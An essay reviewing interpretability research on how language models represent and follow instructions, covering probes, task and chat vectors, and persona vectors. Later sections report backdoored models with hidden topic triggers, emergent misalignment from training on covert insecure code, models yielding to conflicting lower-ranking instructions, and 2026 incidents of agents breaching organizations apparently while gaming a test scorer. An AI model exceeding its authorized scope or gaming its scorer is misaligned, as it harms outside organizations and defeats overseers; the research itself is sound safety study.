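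Telling a language model to give opposites and showing it examples of opposites have partly different effects inside the model. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted vectors from short instructions and found that these relied on partly different attention heads than vectors extracted from examples. Using both kinds of vector together worked better than using only one.

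In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied instructions in OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. In one pair of instructions, one asks for an animal's typical color and the other asks whether it can fly, so the right answer for the same animal depends on the instruction. They took the activations at the punctuation mark that ends the instruction and inserted them into a run whose prompt contained only a filler token and the animal. This moved the right answer up the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model had evidently summarized the instruction before it processed the animal's name.

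Inserting activations from two layers together improved the ranking by more than the sum of their separate improvements, so researchers who test one layer at a time will underestimate what each contributes. A linear probe also classified instructions by task with over 98% accuracy, however they were worded, in both the base and tuned models.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues think instruction tuning gives these summaries a new role. In their account, the early layers handle different instructions in nearly the same way, and the summary then selects which attention heads carry information in the later layers. They call tuning "indispensable" for this, which is hard to reconcile with the three handwritten rules that produced some instruction following in an untuned model. However, the two papers used different models and very different tests, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues could trace these paths only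 in the smaller models. Tuning may strengthen a selection that the base model already makes weakly.

### Predicting whether a model will comply

A model can represent an instruction accurately and still not follow it. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, trained linear probes to predict from a chat model's activations whether its reply would follow the instruction. They measured how often a probe gave a higher score to a prompt the model went on to follow than to one it didn't, where guessing would be right half the time.

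When the tasks were new but the types of instruction were familiar, the probes were right 74–88% of the time. For example, a probe could learn from essays with a required keyword and then make predictions about emails with one. When the type of instruction was new, accuracy fell to 50–56%.

Shifting the activations in the direction of success made the models comply slightly more often, so the direction has some influence on the reply. But it isn't a general sign of compliance, because a probe trained on keywords doesn't work for length limits. The models seem to contain something that helps them include keywords and something else that helps them keep replies short, and "follows instructions" seems to be our name for the collection. This is consistent with Fodor's view, though he was thinking of different brains and machines, not different requests to one model.

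*Representations in Motion* (2026) hints at something more general. It measures how activations rotate from layer to layer when models are instructed to lie, flatter or hallucinate, and finds that the pattern is weaker in models that don't reliably follow the instruction. However, the pattern could depend on the tasks chosen, as Heo and colleagues' direction did.

### Subtracting one model from another

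All these findings are about activations, but there is also a way to isolate what training did to the weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the "task vector", the weights after training on a task minus the weights before:

τ = θ(after) − θ(before).

Adding τ to another copy of the model can give that copy the ability, and subtracting it can remove the ability.

Network 1 from the XOR example computes ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). If training changes the −2 to −1, the network outputs 1 whenever at least one input is on, which is the function OR. The task vector is then +1 for the second hidden unit's outgoing weight and 0 for every other weight. If we swap the hidden units in a copy of network 1 and then add the task vector, the outgoing weight of 1 becomes 2, because it now belongs to the second hidden unit.

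| x1, x2 | Network 1 | Network 1 plus τ | Swapped copy | Swapped copy plus τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The swapped copy computes the same function as network 1, but adding the task vector τ makes only one of them compute OR. A task vector's effect therefore depends on how the network's units are arranged.

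Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, applied this method to instruction following. They subtracted the weights of Llama 2 from those of Llama-2-chat, its instruction-tuned version. They then added the difference to a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights that had been further trained on 3.1 billion tokens of Chinese text. The resulting model answered requests in Chinese, although it had never been trained on Chinese instructions.

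GPT-4 rated answers to 80 questions from the model with the difference added, giving them an average of 7.03 out of 10. A copy that Huang and colleagues had instead trained on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and responses averaged 6.13. With a second Chinese model, direct training scored higher than adding the difference (7.58 against 7.07), and doing both scored highest. Adding only half the difference to this second model scored 4.61. The ratings covered usefulness and correctness as well as compliance, so they don't measure instruction following alone.

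This is good evidence against a strong form of the kind reading. Huang and colleagues found a weight-level quantity in one pair of models and used it to correctly predict how a third would behave. But the Chinese model was descended from Llama 2, and further training had presumably left its units in nearly the same order. A model trained from a new random start would be more like the swapped copy, and someone would have to line up its units before applying the quantity.

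Even among related models, adding a difference may disturb other abilities. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), which studies models that connect images with text, argues that task arithmetic needs "weight disentanglement", which roughly means that the weight changes for one task affect the model's outputs only on that task's inputs. The eight egg weights in Network B met this condition perfectly because of their input code, but a large model can meet it only approximately.

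Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger refined the method in 2025. They trained one copy of a model toward a behavior and another toward its opposite, then subtracted one copy's weight changes from the other's. This cancels some changes unrelated to the behavior, such as a shift toward the style of the training text.

These researchers knew that a difference in weights concerned instructions because they knew how the models had been trained, not because they had discovered it from the numbers. The difference makes the generalization usable at the level of weights, but someone who found the same list of numbers without a label would have to add it to a model and talk to the result to find out what it did.

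### Getting a model to describe its own changes

People might not always have to supply the labels. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to produce English descriptions of how their own weights had changed. These models resemble the trained predictors that estimate an image classifier's accuracy from its weights, except that their output is a description.

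Goel and colleagues made 4,760 small sets of weight changes for a model. Each set made the model bring up a particular topic, but only if the user's message began with a certain code. For instance, one altered copy of Qwen3-8B brought basketball into its answer about language models if the code was right and answered normally otherwise. The researchers used 4,660 of these sets to train an add-on, another small set of weight changes that makes an altered model name its topic when asked.

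They tested the add-on on the other 100 sets and had a language model score the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, answers averaged 4.76 with the add-on, compared with 1.21 from asking the altered model directly. The add-on's average stayed above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, even though its training had included no invisible-character triggers.

The add-ons have clear limits. One trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 at summarizing what a model had learned from news stories, barely better than asking the model directly. Goel and colleagues also trained add-ons to report the three-digit code that triggers the behavior, and these were right in 0 of 500 cases across five models. The researchers suspect that the code is harder to report than the behavior for the same reason that someone reading a password-checking program can see what it does when the password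 is right but would struggle to work out the password.

So the method can identify what a change does without identifying when the change takes effect. It also works only for changes to the one model that the add-on was trained for. Goel and colleagues don't know whether an add-on responds to the weights themselves or to the activations that the altered weights produce, so their result doesn't yet show that the topic can be identified from the weights alone.

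### Insecure code and bad character

Some weight changes have unintended effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which it wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

The result surprised the researchers, even though they knew the training data was "insecure code", and a list of the changed weights would not have led anyone to expect it either. It made sense afterwards when described in terms of character. Someone who slips flaws into other people's programs is probably untrustworthy in other ways, and a model trained on human writing may have learned that association.

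That description also fits a comparison in the same study. Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but with the user asking for it for a computer security class. The broad misbehavior didn't appear. The difference between the two cases lay in what writing the code suggested about the writer.

Researchers have since looked for character traits inside models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Anthropic's method for finding "persona vectors". An automated procedure takes a description of a trait in ordinary English and uses it to get some replies that show the trait and some that don't. The persona vector is the average of the activations for the first group minus the average for the second. Adding a multiple of this vector to the model's activations during a reply strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.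 Engineers can also monitor how far a model's activations lie in that direction.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, asked why narrow training affects some answers more than others. They found that activations on the test questions alone, taken before the narrow training, could help predict how misaligned each answer would be afterwards. The training also shifted activations in similar directions for training prompts and test questions. They describe some of the evidence only as "potential signals".

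This is a partial success for the internal approach. Once researchers had the idea of a bad character, they could find directions that matched it and predict some of the outcome before the weights changed. But the search for a persona vector begins with a word like "evil" or "flattering". The explanation reading is most plausible here, because researchers use the higher-level word to choose which of the many possible directions to examine.

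### Exceptions, or the wrong generalization?

Fodor allowed special-science laws to have exceptions that only a lower-level science can explain, and Dennett allowed a description to list exceptions, though each one adds bits to it. Neither view justifies calling every failure an exception. If the failures share a condition that we can state in terms of instructions, we should rewrite the generalization to include that condition.

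*IHEval* (2025), for example, tests whether models give priority to instructions from a higher-ranking source, such as the company that deploys the model, over those from a lower-ranking one, such as a document the model reads. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from early 2024, averaged 84.0 when the sources didn't conflict and 33.9 when they did. On one classification task, it fell from 100 to 2.3. Failures this consistent under a known condition aren't occasional slips, so "follows instructions" was true of the model only when the instructions agreed.

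The failures of 2026 were more serious. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) examined how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports similar breaches in tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

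These cases may need different answers. In a badly configured test, a model can attack a real company while following its instructions, because the people who wrote them were wrong about what the target was. No description of the model's weights could show that it had exceeded its authority, because that authority depends on an agreement between people.

The Hugging Face case looks more like a misstated generalization. "Does what it is told" and "does what gets a high score" lead to the same predictions unless the rules stand in the way of a high score. If METR is right about the agents' aim, the failures came where the two descriptions lead to different predictions, as we would expect if the second were more accurate. The second is still incomplete, because some agents didn't take part in the attack. A better generalization would include how often agents break a rule that stands between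 them and a high score, and whether stating the rule more clearly changes that.

The published methods suggest that it would have been difficult to tell the two descriptions apart beforehand using evidence from inside the models. Heo and colleagues' probes failed on new types of instruction, and "stay inside this test environment" is a different type from "use this keyword". Goel and colleagues' add-ons could identify a hidden behavior but not its trigger, which was the important part here. A persona vector for breaking rules to win might have helped if someone had thought to build one. Anyone with that idea could also have written a test in which following the rules lowers the score, and counted how often the agents followed them.
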